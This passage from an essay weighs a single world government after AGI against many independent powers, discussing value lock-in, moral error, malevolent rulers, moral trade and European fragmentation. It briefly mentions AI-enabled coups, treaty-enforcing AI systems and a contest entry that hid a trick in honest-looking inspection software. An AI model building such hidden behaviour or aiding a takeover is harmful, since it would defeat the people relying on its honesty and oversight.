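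A thousand years of totalitarianism would be horrific for everyone who lived through it. But if civilisation then recovered, and had used up few resources in the meantime, it would lose only about one part in five million of the reachable galaxies to the delay. So Caplan's 5% can't simply be used as p in the formula. Most of the expected loss comes from the regimes that would go on to last millions of years, and Caplan doesn't estimate how many would.

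### How ten years could become forever

A regime might not have to solve all these problems before it took power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can secure their position for only ten years. They use that time to make it very likely that they will keep power for another 20, then use those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A regime could therefore pass the point of no return long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule.

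Whether leaders can hold power forever depends less on the length of each period than on whether their risk of losing power keeps falling from one period to the next. Suppose each period is twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 10% chance of losing power in each. They have about a 17% chance of surviving the 17 periods needed to last a million years, and a 2% chance of surviving the 37 needed to last a trillion. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, their chance of lasting forever is about 81%.

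The first steps could also look reasonable. AGI might cause so many technological and political upheavals in a single year that leaders would want more stability just to survive. Once they had paid for systems that monitor AI and enforce agreements, it might be cheap to keep them running for a few more centuries. A world government might likewise begin by enforcing a few minimal norms that everyone accepts, and its successors might add others one by one. So a constitution that is harmless when adopted can still raise p.

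### Lock-in without a single ruler

Values could be locked in even if no single group held all the power. A country with AGI could fix its own constitution for as long as it stayed independent. If territory in space is easier to defend than to attack, whoever happened to be strong or rich when settlement began would control most of the future. Control might go to whoever launched first or bid the most at an auction. Even a carefully designed procedure for sharing out the stars might be based on a moral mistake.

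Individuals could also help fix values for good. Forethought suggests that religious zealots might edit their minds so that no evidence could shake their faith, and that political extremists might do the same to prove their loyalty. If these people were immortal and owned galaxies, their views could last as long as any dictator's.

Separate powers could even make their treaties permanent by jointly building AI systems to enforce them and giving those systems control of both sides' weapons. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi doubts that rivals could trust such "treaty bots". In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote nuclear inspection software that looked honest but contained a hidden trick. The winning program could make an object with very little fissile material pass as a warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it still had. If rivals could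 trust the bots, a treaty could lock in a mistake as firmly as a world government could, at least on the subjects it covered.

Competition might also lock in values that nobody chose. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported larger populations, which won the land. Assadi points out that technological change has since kept altering which ways of life have the advantage. If invention stops, the practices that are most competitive at that point could stay dominant indefinitely.

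Only the additional lock-in that unification causes should therefore count against it. Let b be the share of the endowment that independent powers would, on average, end up using under permanently flawed values. To keep the comparison simple, suppose that those values achieve nothing, that other values achieve everything possible, and that policing is free. The unified order is then better when 1 − p is greater than (1 − w)(1 − b), which is the same as

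p − b < w(1 − b)

The left side is the extra risk from unification. If conflict wastes 10% of resources, the limits are as follows.

| Flawed lock-in among separate powers (b) | Break-even chance for a unified order (p) | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points |
| 30% | 37% | 7 points |
| 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| 90% | 91% | 1 point |

Unification is slightly better than separate powers if it has a 35% chance of locking in flawed values and separate powers would lose 30% of the endowment in the same way. The 35% risk alone is therefore not a reason to reject it. But the table also shows that the extra risk worth accepting shrinks as b rises, because peace then saves fewer resources that would have been used well.

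Caplan's 0.1% is the chance of a totalitarian *world* government if the number of countries doesn't fall. It leaves out countries that might lock in bad values within their own borders, so it is not an estimate of b. 80,000 Hours thinks that a totalitarian party entrenching itself in one great power may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. The comparison needs an estimate of how much of the future would be lost this way without unification, but nobody seems to have made one.

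The extra risk of lock-in from unification also depends on how easily the separate powers could conquer one another. Unification removes foreign examples to learn from and the chance to emigrate in any case. If conquest is easy, it also removes the threat of invasion, which is a much stronger source of change, though that change could be for the worse.

### Would values drift anyway?

Hanson doubts that anyone could fix values so firmly. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that immortality is not enough, because firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan and their values still often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, yet it "consistently rots". He adds that even if one power controlled Earth's civilisation for a very long time, it would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

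Hanson's examples of nations and software are weak. Nations change largely because their members die and new ones grow up with different views, which the stored minds are meant to prevent. Software usually stops working because the programs and machines around it change, and that would happen much less once there was little left to invent. Hanson has a stronger case for doubting that anyone could keep an AI system's values separate from everything else it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* also treats this separation as one of its least certain steps.

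Even very slow drift in values would matter over cosmic time. If a regime's values had only a one in 1,000 chance of changing in each million years, they would almost certainly change within ten billion. But drift may only delay lock-in. Forethought argues that if a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state that it won't leave, it will eventually enter one. This applies to independent powers as much as to a unified order.

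Distance raises a different doubt, because no central government could rule other galaxies by sending orders. Writing in Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres raises the idea of a cosmic government that would keep the peace as the state, Thomas Hobbes's "Leviathan", does among individuals. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Torres thinks nobody could create one between the stars and expects settled space to fall into a war of all against all. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture largely flawed.

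If Torres is right, a ruler couldn't police distant colonies. But policing might be unnecessary if every ship carried the same minds, the same tests and the same rules for settling disputes between colonies. Uniformity would then depend on how well the copies kept their values. Settling space in a few long jumps, as Sandberg and Armstrong proposed, would also leave fewer occasions for error than stopping at one star after another, as Hanson's colonists do.

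Some colonies would probably still drift from the original values. If each of 20 billion galaxies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting, about 20,000 would do so, and the original values would still prevail in the other 99.9999%. The colonies that drifted could undo the lock-in only by taking territory from the others, and strong defences would stop them. A flaw that all the copies shared would be far more disruptive, because every colony might drift in the same direction.

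Values would also be harder to change once ships had left for other galaxies. Assadi notes that a world government could rule for a million years and still dissolve. If it had stayed on Earth, its successors would lose only about one part in 5,000 of the reachable galaxies. If it had first sent out ships at close to the speed of light, no later ship could overtake them. A radio message could still tell most of the colonies that people at home had changed their minds, but the machines there might be programmed to ignore it.

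## How much value flawed or factional goals would lose

The claim that lock-in could mean losing nearly all of the future's potential value depends on whether almost-right values are good enough. If they are, an order could keep them fixed for a trillion years and lose very little. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that they usually aren't, because only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value.

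They measure value by comparing gambles. If a future is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction, it is worth half of the best. This makes it surprisingly hard for a future to score well. Imagine a hundred billion people in the solar system, all of them happy, free and at peace, with almost no suffering among animals or machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a common-sense utopia. If it is worth less than 60% of the best future, then a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of extinction would be a better prospect than getting it for certain. They admit that this isn't intuitive. (It doesn't follow that anyone should take the gamble, since it may be wrong to run such risks with other people's lives.)

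### One error out of five

Part of the argument is that value may be a product of several factors. Take an order that scores 1, the maximum, for happiness, freedom, diversity and knowledge, and 0.1 for its treatment of digital minds (minds that run on computers). Its value is

1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.1

so it loses 90% of what was possible, even though its average score is 0.82. If the other four scores were 0.9, the value would fall to about 0.07. But if value were the average of the five scores instead of their product, the single error would cost only 18%.

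Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person whose life is going well except for severe depression, and whose wellbeing may be closer to a typical person's than to that of people with the best lives. The comparison makes multiplication plausible for some goods, but it doesn't show that every factor can fall close to zero. If the lowest possible score were 0.5, one error could never remove more than half of the value. The factors may also rise and fall together. If a society that handled one issue well handled all five equally well, the average future in the toy model of random scores would achieve about 17% of the possible value instead of about 3%.

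Neglect of digital minds could cause a large loss even without multiplication. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if such minds exist, they will greatly outnumber biological ones. Suppose that 999 minds in every 1,000 are digital, that the law treats them as software for their owners to use as they like, and that their lives go a tenth as well as they could. Everyone else has a perfect life. The average is then

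0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.1 ≈ 0.1

and the future again loses about 90% of its value. The digital minds don't have to suffer for this to happen. It is enough that their lives are much worse than they could have been.

The people in charge might never notice that their goals were flawed. Forethought points out that much past moral progress happened because wronged groups protested, went on strike and argued their case. Farmed chickens can't do this, and owners could design digital minds that enjoyed serving them and never complained. But no policy is safe on every moral view. If digital minds could vote and multiplied faster than humans, they would soon control politics, and on a view that gives human values special importance, that could lose almost all value.

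### Pleasant lives on linear and bounded views

On a linear view, where value grows in proportion to the resources used, a common-sense utopia loses nearly all the possible value because it is small. Even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of that value. A unified order that settled every reachable galaxy would avoid this loss, but to achieve most of the possible value it would also have to use the galaxies in nearly the best way, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think few uses come close.

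They reason that some arrangement of matter must produce the most value per unit of resources. It might be as large as a planet, or it might be a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it produces 100 times as much value as ordinary pleasant lives would with the same resources, an order that fills every galaxy with such lives achieves 1% of the possible value.

The direct evidence for such a large gap is thin. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Dostoevsky wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness his epilepsy brought, though Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating. These reports suggest that human experiences vary a lot in intensity, but they don't show how much matter and energy a better experience would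 need, or what other kinds of mind could feel.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that being unsure whether the best uses are far better than the rest is enough to make the expected gap large. That is true, but its implications depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best use is twice as good as pleasant lives, and a 10% chance that it is 1,000 times as good. If pleasant lives count as 1 in both cases, the best use is worth about 102 on average, so pleasant lives seem worth about 1% of the best. If the best use counts as 1 instead, pleasant lives are worth 0.5 in the first case and 0.001 in the second, which averages to about 45% of the best.

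Flawed goals can lose much less value on a bounded view than on a linear one. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded one. A world government that locked in this utopia would lose 99.99% of the possible value on the linear view but only 20% on the bounded view.

Bounded views are this forgiving only if they put a low ceiling on the difference our civilisation makes, and subtract bad things from good things before applying the ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that small changes then affect value too much. If millions of galaxies of good things were exactly cancelled by galaxies of bad things, the total would be zero, as with extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make this a mostly great future. Views that count only the difference we make can also rank one option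 above another that is at least as likely to reach any given level of total value.

These objections are serious, but a linear view also implies, implausibly, that a tiny chance of a vast future is better than a guaranteed utopia. It therefore seems reasonable to give some weight to both kinds of view. Anyone who does so can't assume that an imperfect order would lose nearly everything.

### Futures worse than nothing

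An order that did active harm would lose more than 100% of the possible value. If it used all its resources to create suffering, and that suffering was as bad as the best use of those resources would be good, it would lose 200%. Suffering may also count for more than happiness. MacAskill's draft work on moral uncertainty suggests giving bad things about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things. With a weight of 10, the same order would lose 1,100%.

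On views that limit how good the future can be but not how bad, the possible loss is greater still. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by valuing the worst future at −10,000, on a scale where the best is worth 1. A one in 10,000 chance of that worst future would cancel out the value of an otherwise certain best future.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse says the essays set aside negative futures to keep the argument focused, though he doesn't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore. *No Easy Eutopia* therefore mainly argues that a future could be better than nothing and still lose much of the value of the best one. Assessing the risk of a future worse than nothing requires separate evidence, much of it about who would be in charge.

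Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare two gambles that resemble the choice about unification. The safer one gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The riskier one gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Someone who is unsure which moral view is right needs a common scale to compare value across views, and which gamble is better depends on the scale they choose.

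If every view gives the same value to the gap between extinction and the best future, the riskier gamble is far worse than extinction, because one view puts no limit on how much bad things can count. If every view has the same spread of values across likely futures, the two gambles are nearly equal, with the safer one slightly better. Comparing the views two at a time, and matching them where they seem to agree, makes the riskier gamble clearly better.

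Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the first method because it makes moral views depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under that method, this discovery should have cut the influence of linear views on choices of a fixed size by the same factor, which seems absurd. But rejecting one method doesn't establish another, and a unified order that could turn out either superb or terrible might be a good bet under one method and a bad bet under another.

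### Honest mistakes and narrow factions

A unified order could end up with bad values because nearly everyone sincerely made the same moral mistake, or because a small group took control and imposed its own goals. Both could waste the same number of galaxies, but they affect the comparison with a multipolar order differently.

Independent powers would often make the same honest mistake, as the ancient Mediterranean states did with slavery, so preventing unification would save little of the value lost. Farming is a present-day example, since tens of billions of animals live miserable lives on farms every year, under many kinds of government.

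A faction's goals would normally affect only the territory it held, but unification could extend them to everyone else's. Factional rule therefore fits the argument against unification better than honest moral mistakes do, though honest mistakes may be more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or cruel punishments, and that even the victims often didn't see these as wrong.

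### Who would seize supreme power

Factions might be especially dangerous because of the people who lead them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing long term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann argue that dictators with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history.

Such cases show that people with these traits can become rulers and do immense harm. They don't show how common the traits are among people who seize power, because the list includes only rulers behind catastrophes. An estimate would need a sample that also included little-known coup leaders. It would also need a better way to assess character than reading biographies, since a ruler may order killings out of fear or calculation without enjoying them.

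*What is malevolence?* raises the more general concern that people in positions of power are probably substantially more likely than others to behave malevolently, partly because malevolent traits are correlated with gaining and keeping power. It also advises against dividing people into the malevolent and everyone else, because the traits lie on a continuum.

A simple calculation shows what such a correlation could imply. Suppose that one person in 100 is a sadist, and that sadists are ten times as likely as other people to seize supreme power. The chance that a ruler is a sadist is then

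(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 9%

Even with strong selection, only 9% of rulers would be sadists, but they could outweigh the rest. If the other rulers achieved half of the possible value, and each sadist used everything to create suffering with a weight of 10, the average would be about −0.46, which is much worse than extinction.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that a sadist would want suffering on a cosmic scale. The sadists we know of want power over particular people, and might lose interest long before their victims filled a galaxy. If each used only 1% of resources for cruelty and wasted the rest, the average would be about 0.45, nearly the same as if they had wasted everything. How cruelly rulers treat the people around them is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with billions of galaxies.

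In a podcast interview, MacAskill said that becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism, sadism and similar traits. A commenter on *How to make the future better* replied that seizing power with AI might take more technical foresight, and less political manoeuvring and will to dominate people. The commenter also has a low opinion of the average person's values, and is not sure that such a dictator would be worse than average.

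Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects the people most likely to stage such a coup. The first two groups have already competed for power in the usual way, so the reply applies mainly to AI project leaders. Even among them, willingness to overthrow a government is some evidence about a person's character.

### Rulers with more than they want

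A selfish ruler might still be fairly harmless. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson expects that someone who seized the world would probably be self-obsessed, and could be vengeful or sadistic. But he notes that such people often treat others badly to get what they want. A ruler with no rivals and unlimited wealth would have less need to do that, and might behave better.

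A ruler might also run out of selfish uses for galaxies. If each additional galaxy adds less to the ruler's own satisfaction, while helping others stays equally worthwhile to the ruler, then even slight concern for others will eventually win. Suppose the ruler's satisfaction from keeping x galaxies out of a total of T is

ln(x) + a(T − x)

where a measures how much the ruler cares about what others could do with a galaxy. The ruler does best to keep 1/a galaxies, however many there are. If that came to a million, the ruler would still give away 99.995% of the 20 billion galaxies.

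But the ruler might also get diminishing returns from giving. If the second term were b × ln(T − x), the ruler would give away a fixed share of their wealth, b / (1 + b), however rich they became. With b at 0.06, that share is less than 6%.

Today's billionaires behave more like the second kind of ruler. Forethought estimates that they own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. At a 5% return, their wealth would earn $800 billion a year, so they give away about 6% of that income. In rich countries, wealthier people may give a smaller proportion than others. This is weak evidence about how someone who owned galaxies would behave, because billionaires still have rivals and may plan to give more later. But it gives little reason to expect people to become generous once they have everything they need.

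Some selfish wants have no limit. Forethought imagines people who collect galaxies like stamps, build endless shrines to themselves or want larger works of art than their rivals have. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* describes people who want simulations of themselves and value each one 1,000 times as much as the same resources spent on something everyone values. If their preferences for the simulations and for the shared good were both linear, a ruler with these preferences would fill every galaxy with simulations and leave nothing for anyone else.

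Commenters on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagree about whether human wants are ever satisfied. One notes that people in hot climates now consider air conditioning a necessity, an idea that would have sounded ridiculous 200 years ago. Another replies that beyond physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, so a ruler would want to keep other humans around. The first answers that artificial companions might do just as well. Even if they didn't, a ruler who kept people around in order to be feared would offer little reassurance.

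An indifferent ruler could turn out better than a generous one. Suppose a ruler keeps 1% of the galaxies for worthless purposes, prevents war, and leaves the rest to the people who would have owned them anyway. The future would lose only 1% of its value compared with a peaceful multipolar order, and would be better than any multipolar order that wasted more than 1% on conflict. But galaxies are also a source of power, so a ruler who feared rebellion would be reluctant to hand over billions of them without controlling how the new owners used them.

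### Would good advice be enough?

Many people are more optimistic about a single ruler than these arguments support. MacAskill writes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* that a surprising number of people have told him a world ruled by one person would have quite a good chance of ending up near-best.

Their optimism depends on superintelligent advisers, who could correct the mistakes about facts or logic that cause much moral disagreement. Bostrom has suggested that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that even the greatest philosophers are barely capable of it. With enough computing power, a ruler could simulate millions of years of their own reflection from many different starting points, then act on the conclusions. If everyone who reflected long enough reached the same correct view, it would hardly matter who the ruler was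 at the start.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that people's values are unlikely to converge. People agree on a lot today because health, wealth and freedom help with almost any goal. Once technology can provide whatever people ultimately care about, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants could prefer completely different worlds. Some of today's agreement also exists because people have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president announced a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

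Small differences between people's initial views could grow as they reflect. Forethought models reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave people ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls them towards the truth, so it illustrates the disagreement with the optimists but doesn't resolve it.

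When people reflect on their values, they may also differ in how much they trust their intuitions, how much they value a simple theory, and how far they are willing to move from what they believe now. If no objective moral truth settles these questions, two people could reason without error and still disagree. Even two people who wanted to maximise happiness would have to agree on exactly which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Forethought compares such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomically large haystack.

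If there is an objective moral truth, convergence is more likely, but the truth might be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it. Someone who suspected that acting on it would require great sacrifices could avoid learning it, and someone who learned it might not care. Years of reflection might convince you that your partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, and a dictator could use superintelligent advisers in the same way.

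The lack of motivation seems the most serious of these problems for a dictatorship. Advisers can answer only the questions a ruler is willing to ask, and someone who seized the world to pursue a cause has shown great confidence in it. A ruler who took power reluctantly, or an assembly with a duty to hear opposing arguments, might use the same advice much better.

Convergence on the correct values would improve separate powers as well as a single ruler, so it doesn't favour one ruler over many. If humans, aliens and machines all tended towards those values, either arrangement could do well, and the losses from war could decide which was better. If hardly anyone converged, nearly every power would waste its territory, whether there was one power or a million. Forethought considers both possibilities more likely than one in which humans converge with one another but not with aliens or machines.

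### If ordinary futures are also poor

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated the future's expected value, given survival, at under 1% of what it might be. Arguments about convergence, and about trade between people with different values, later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, which he revised to 5–10% after studying them in more depth. He is confident that the figure is above 1% only if he sets aside the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls "a big caveat".

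A future worth 5% of the best could still be good, and Moorhouse points out that even one worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could be wildly better than the world today. If 5–10% is also a fair estimate for a multipolar order, an order with flawed values would lose much less relative to a multipolar one than the phrase "near-total loss" suggests. For example, a flawed order worth 5% of the best loses 95% of what is possible, but only half of what separate powers would have achieved if their future were worth 10%.

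The table shows how this changes the break-even probability, assuming that conflict wastes 20% of resources, policing uses no resources, and a sound unified order uses each unit of resources exactly as well as separate powers would.

| Value per unit among separate powers | Value per unit under flawed lock-in | Break-even chance of flawed lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 40% |
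| 0.06 | 0.05 | Above 100% |
| 1 | −1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | −1 | 1.8% |

If separate powers achieve only 6% of what is possible with the four-fifths of resources that war leaves, they achieve 4.8% of the total possible value. A flawed unified order would achieve 5%, so unification is slightly better even if flawed lock-in is certain. If the flawed order would achieve nothing, the break-even chance of lock-in stays at 20%.

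The risk of a harmful regime matters more if ordinary futures would achieve little of what is possible. If separate powers would have achieved only a tenth of it, peace saves much less, but a harmful regime does just as much harm. The acceptable chance of a regime that does as much harm as the best one would do good then falls from 10% to 1.8%. Anyone who shares MacAskill's low estimate of ordinary futures therefore has less reason to fear a ruler who uses the galaxies for something mediocre, and more reason to fear one who fills them with suffering.

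## What several independent powers protect

On average, a single ruler and many separate powers drawn from the same pool put the same share of the endowment to good use. So independence must do more than spread the risk to make up for the losses from war. It might keep some territory in the hands of people with minority values, let people with different values trade, or give societies more chances to correct their mistakes.

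### Territory for minority values

Suppose 1% of people have an unusual view of how to use galaxies. If they have their own state with a proportional share of territory, 1% of the galaxies will serve that view, but none will under a unified order where a majority decides how to use everything. Forethought points out that a majority could ban activities it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Voters might also vote to show loyalty to a social group instead of judging what is best.

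The minority needs control over resources, and a state is only one way to get it. A unified order that let every citizen own an equal share of all resources would also leave 1% of the galaxies to the minority. Separate states protect the minority's values only if borders roughly separate people by their values. If the minority makes up 1% of the population in each of 100 states, it will be outvoted in all of them.

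Small states can also be worse for minorities than large ones. In *The Economics of Political Borders*, the economist Enrico Spolaore (2012) contrasts the Ottoman Empire, an autocracy that could tolerate very different minorities, with the smaller and more democratic states of the past two centuries, which often tried to make their citizens alike in language and culture. He also recalls James Madison's reply to opponents of the US constitution, who thought a republic with such a large and varied population was absurd. Madison argued that a majority would find it harder to impose its will on a minority in a larger and more varied community. If Madison was right, a world federation could be safer for minorities than a hundred small democracies, though his argument doesn't apply to a dictatorship.

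On a linear view, representation adds expected value only if it leads to something else, such as trade.

### Trade between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals, while Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to the poor and he will stop eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it.

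People with directly opposed aims can also trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would largely cancel out, they both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's. Each believes the two donations together would do as much good as $500 for their own side, so giving the $2,000 to Oxfam is better if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Rival powers that were using galaxies for opposite causes could make a similar bargain.

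The possible gains from trade are largest when people want very different amounts. In an example from Forethought, most people have common-sense moral views and would be satisfied with a utopia in the Milky Way. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, the utilitarians give up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the others lose almost nothing they care about. If the two groups split the galaxies equally and never traded, the utilitarians would get half of what they wanted.

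Other differences could make trade worthwhile. Some people might want rocky planets to live on, or care more about nearby galaxies than distant ones. Others might want resources sooner, or be more willing to risk finding that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy.

The gains from trade shrink when everyone has linear preferences. Suppose two powers own one galaxy each, and each wants as much as possible of something the other doesn't value. Without trade, each gets one galaxy's worth of what it wants. If they agree to use both galaxies in a way that gives each power a fraction q of what its preferred use would, each gets 2q. They gain only if q is more than a half, and trade can at most double what each gets.

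For example, one power might want pleasure and the other freedom. If they can create societies that are 90% as pleasant as possible and 90% as free as possible, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth. If the best compromise achieves only 40% of each aim, each gets 0.8, less than the 1 it would get alone. With n equal powers, each gets nq instead of 1, so 100 powers could each gain almost a hundredfold only if some use of matter were almost ideal by all 100 of their standards. Forethought doubts that such a use would usually exist.

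Powers with similar values may have less to offer each other than powers with different values. Two people who both think worship is the most important thing, but worship different gods, can't easily combine their aims. Either could probably make a better deal with someone who mainly cares about the environment.

People with linear preferences can gain by buying galaxies from people without them. Forethought guesses that altruists are about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist and everyone else sold their distant galaxies to people with linear preferences, the altruists' share might rise from 0.1% to about 1%. This large gain would still leave 99% of the galaxies serving other aims. That complicates the case against unification, because the linear view that makes locking in flawed values look so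 bad also limits how much trade among independent powers can achieve.

### Sovereign powers or secure rights

To trade, people need to own something, trust the other side to keep its word, and be free to use what they buy. They don't need an army, and two companies in one country can often trade more easily than two hostile states because a court can enforce their contract. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts far more reliable and negotiation far easier, which would help trade both in a unified world and between independent powers.

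Ord explains that people accept a deal only if they prefer it to what would happen without one. Among independent powers, that fallback depends partly on who would win a war, whereas under a unified order it depends on the law. A group with a weak army but secure property could therefore get better terms in a unified order than as an independent state.

But whoever can rewrite the law can change what each party gets if they don't trade, so a majority with that power could confiscate distant galaxies instead of buying them. Moral trade is therefore a good reason to divide ownership widely and protect it. It is a reason for separate sovereign powers only if a single government can't be trusted to respect the property of people it disagrees with.

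*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that even in the far future, markets can allocate goods efficiently, and democracies can provide public goods, correct errors and accommodate people with different values. If so, a single liberal order could offer much of what people hope to get from independent powers. But it would have to stay liberal for a very long time, and there would be no outside power to help restore it if it didn't.

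### Five checks on a failing state

Bostrom lists five things that can limit the damage when one state among many fails. More successful states may overtake it, or they may invade or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and scientific ideas from elsewhere may reach it, and the example of better societies may inspire reform or revolution. A bad singleton would have none of these checks. (Bostrom adds that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to reduce the danger.)

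The first two checks work poorly if territory is easy to defend. A badly run power could fall behind its neighbours and still keep all its galaxies, because invading it would take too many resources. So if people defend a multipolar order on the grounds that settled powers would seldom fight, they can't also count on conquest to remove the worst regimes. If territory were hard to defend, conquest would be a more effective check, but the powers would also waste more resources on war.

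The other three require contact but not war. Emigrants need a government that will let them leave and another that will take them in, and a journey between galaxies would take millions of years. Once there is little left to invent, foreign science will put less pressure on a backward regime. Moral arguments and examples of better societies could still arrive by radio, but rulers might block the messages, and cosmic expansion will eventually prevent messages from arriving at all.

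Weak checks could still be valuable, because even a small chance that flawed powers reform early could make up for what conflict wastes. But this assumes that outside pressure improves flawed powers without making good ones worse.

### What competition rewarded in Europe

The historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited from never having another empire like Rome. He told Stanford News (2019) that empires brought peace and stability but tended to stifle experiment and dissent. After Rome fell, rival political, military, economic and religious groups had to fight, bargain and compromise, which eventually encouraged innovation. In his book *Escape from Rome*, quoted in Labaree's (2020) piece of the same name, Scheidel calls "competitive fragmentation of power" the one essential condition for the breakthroughs that created the modern world.

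According to the theory described in a review in *Reason*, Europe's many small competing states, each with several centres of power, gave people both the room and the incentive to try new things and left elites less able to stop them. Heller, in *Systemic Inter-State Fragmentation Enabled the European Miracle*, adds that the state system also had to be stable enough to preserve the gains from whatever worked best.

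The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that thinkers who offended one ruler could move to another's territory and keep writing for readers across Europe. On this account, Europe benefited from a shared intellectual community as well as from its political divisions. Independent powers that were not in contact with one another would lack such a community.

It is hard to tell how much fragmentation contributed, because Europe is a single case. *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, a review essay on Scheidel's book, examines his claim that another empire was very unlikely to dominate Europe after Rome fell. According to Turchin (2020), in *Review of Escape from Rome*, Scheidel treats geography and ecology as the most important underlying causes. Spolaore (2022), in *The Economic Approach to Political Borders*, describes simulations in which either the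 terrain or the location of productive farmland is enough to explain why Europe stayed divided while China was unified. But the same geography could have helped Europe's economy in other ways, and some of that help may be mistaken for a benefit of political division.

Competition also doesn't always need separate states. Labaree compares Scheidel's Europe with American higher education, where colleges within one country competed for students and money without a strong state or a dominant church to direct them, and the system came to lead the world. Competition among Europe's states did much more harm. Scheidel describes the 1,500 years up to the Second World War as full of conflict.

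The main objection is that competition between states rewards power, not correct moral views. Scheidel's argument is about prosperity and innovation. States lose ground when they are poor or weak, but a state can be rich and strong while holding terrible values. Portugal, Spain, Britain, France and the Netherlands competed for centuries in the Atlantic slave trade, and their rivalry gave each of them a reason to continue. Britain later pressed many other countries to abolish slavery, which Forethought cites as an example of values spreading through outside pressure. The result was good because Britain, a powerful country, had turned against slavery. A powerful country that still favoured slavery could have used the same kind of pressure to preserve it.

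Even a small competitive advantage can decide which values prevail. Suppose half of all powers start with good values, and those values make a power slightly stronger, so the ratio of good powers to bad ones rises by 5% in each round of competition. After 50 rounds, 92% of powers are good. If good values instead make a power slightly weaker, and the ratio falls by 5% each round, only 7% are good. If values have no effect on strength, competition doesn't improve them on average.

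Good values may have been an advantage in recent history. Forethought considers whether liberal values spread because liberal societies tend to do better economically, but it sees no reason to expect this advantage to continue once AI has made human labour economically worthless. It also considers whether the liberal wave was largely a historical accident, and whether countries adopted similar values to trade more easily and avoid war. None of these explanations implies that competition would keep improving values in the far future.

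Independent powers could still correct one another's mistakes by persuasion. If one power discovered that the others were mistreating digital minds, the others couldn't silence it, and they might eventually accept its arguments. This chance of correction is a better reason for independence than the hope that stronger states will have better values, though it depends on rulers being willing to listen.

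### When one government doesn't fit everyone

Even people who make no moral mistakes may want different things from a government. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore based their model in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) on these differences. A larger country can provide courts, defence and other public goods more cheaply per person, but its laws have to cover people with more varied preferences.

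Spolaore gives a simple version with three equally populated regions, North, Centre and South. Suppose an independent government costs each resident 30 and a shared one costs 10, so a union saves everyone 20. But the union adopts the laws that the Centre prefers, and for people in the North and South, living under those laws is as bad as losing 25.

| Region | Saving per person | Loss from unsuitable laws | Net gain from union |
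|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Centre | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| South | 20 | 25 | −5 |

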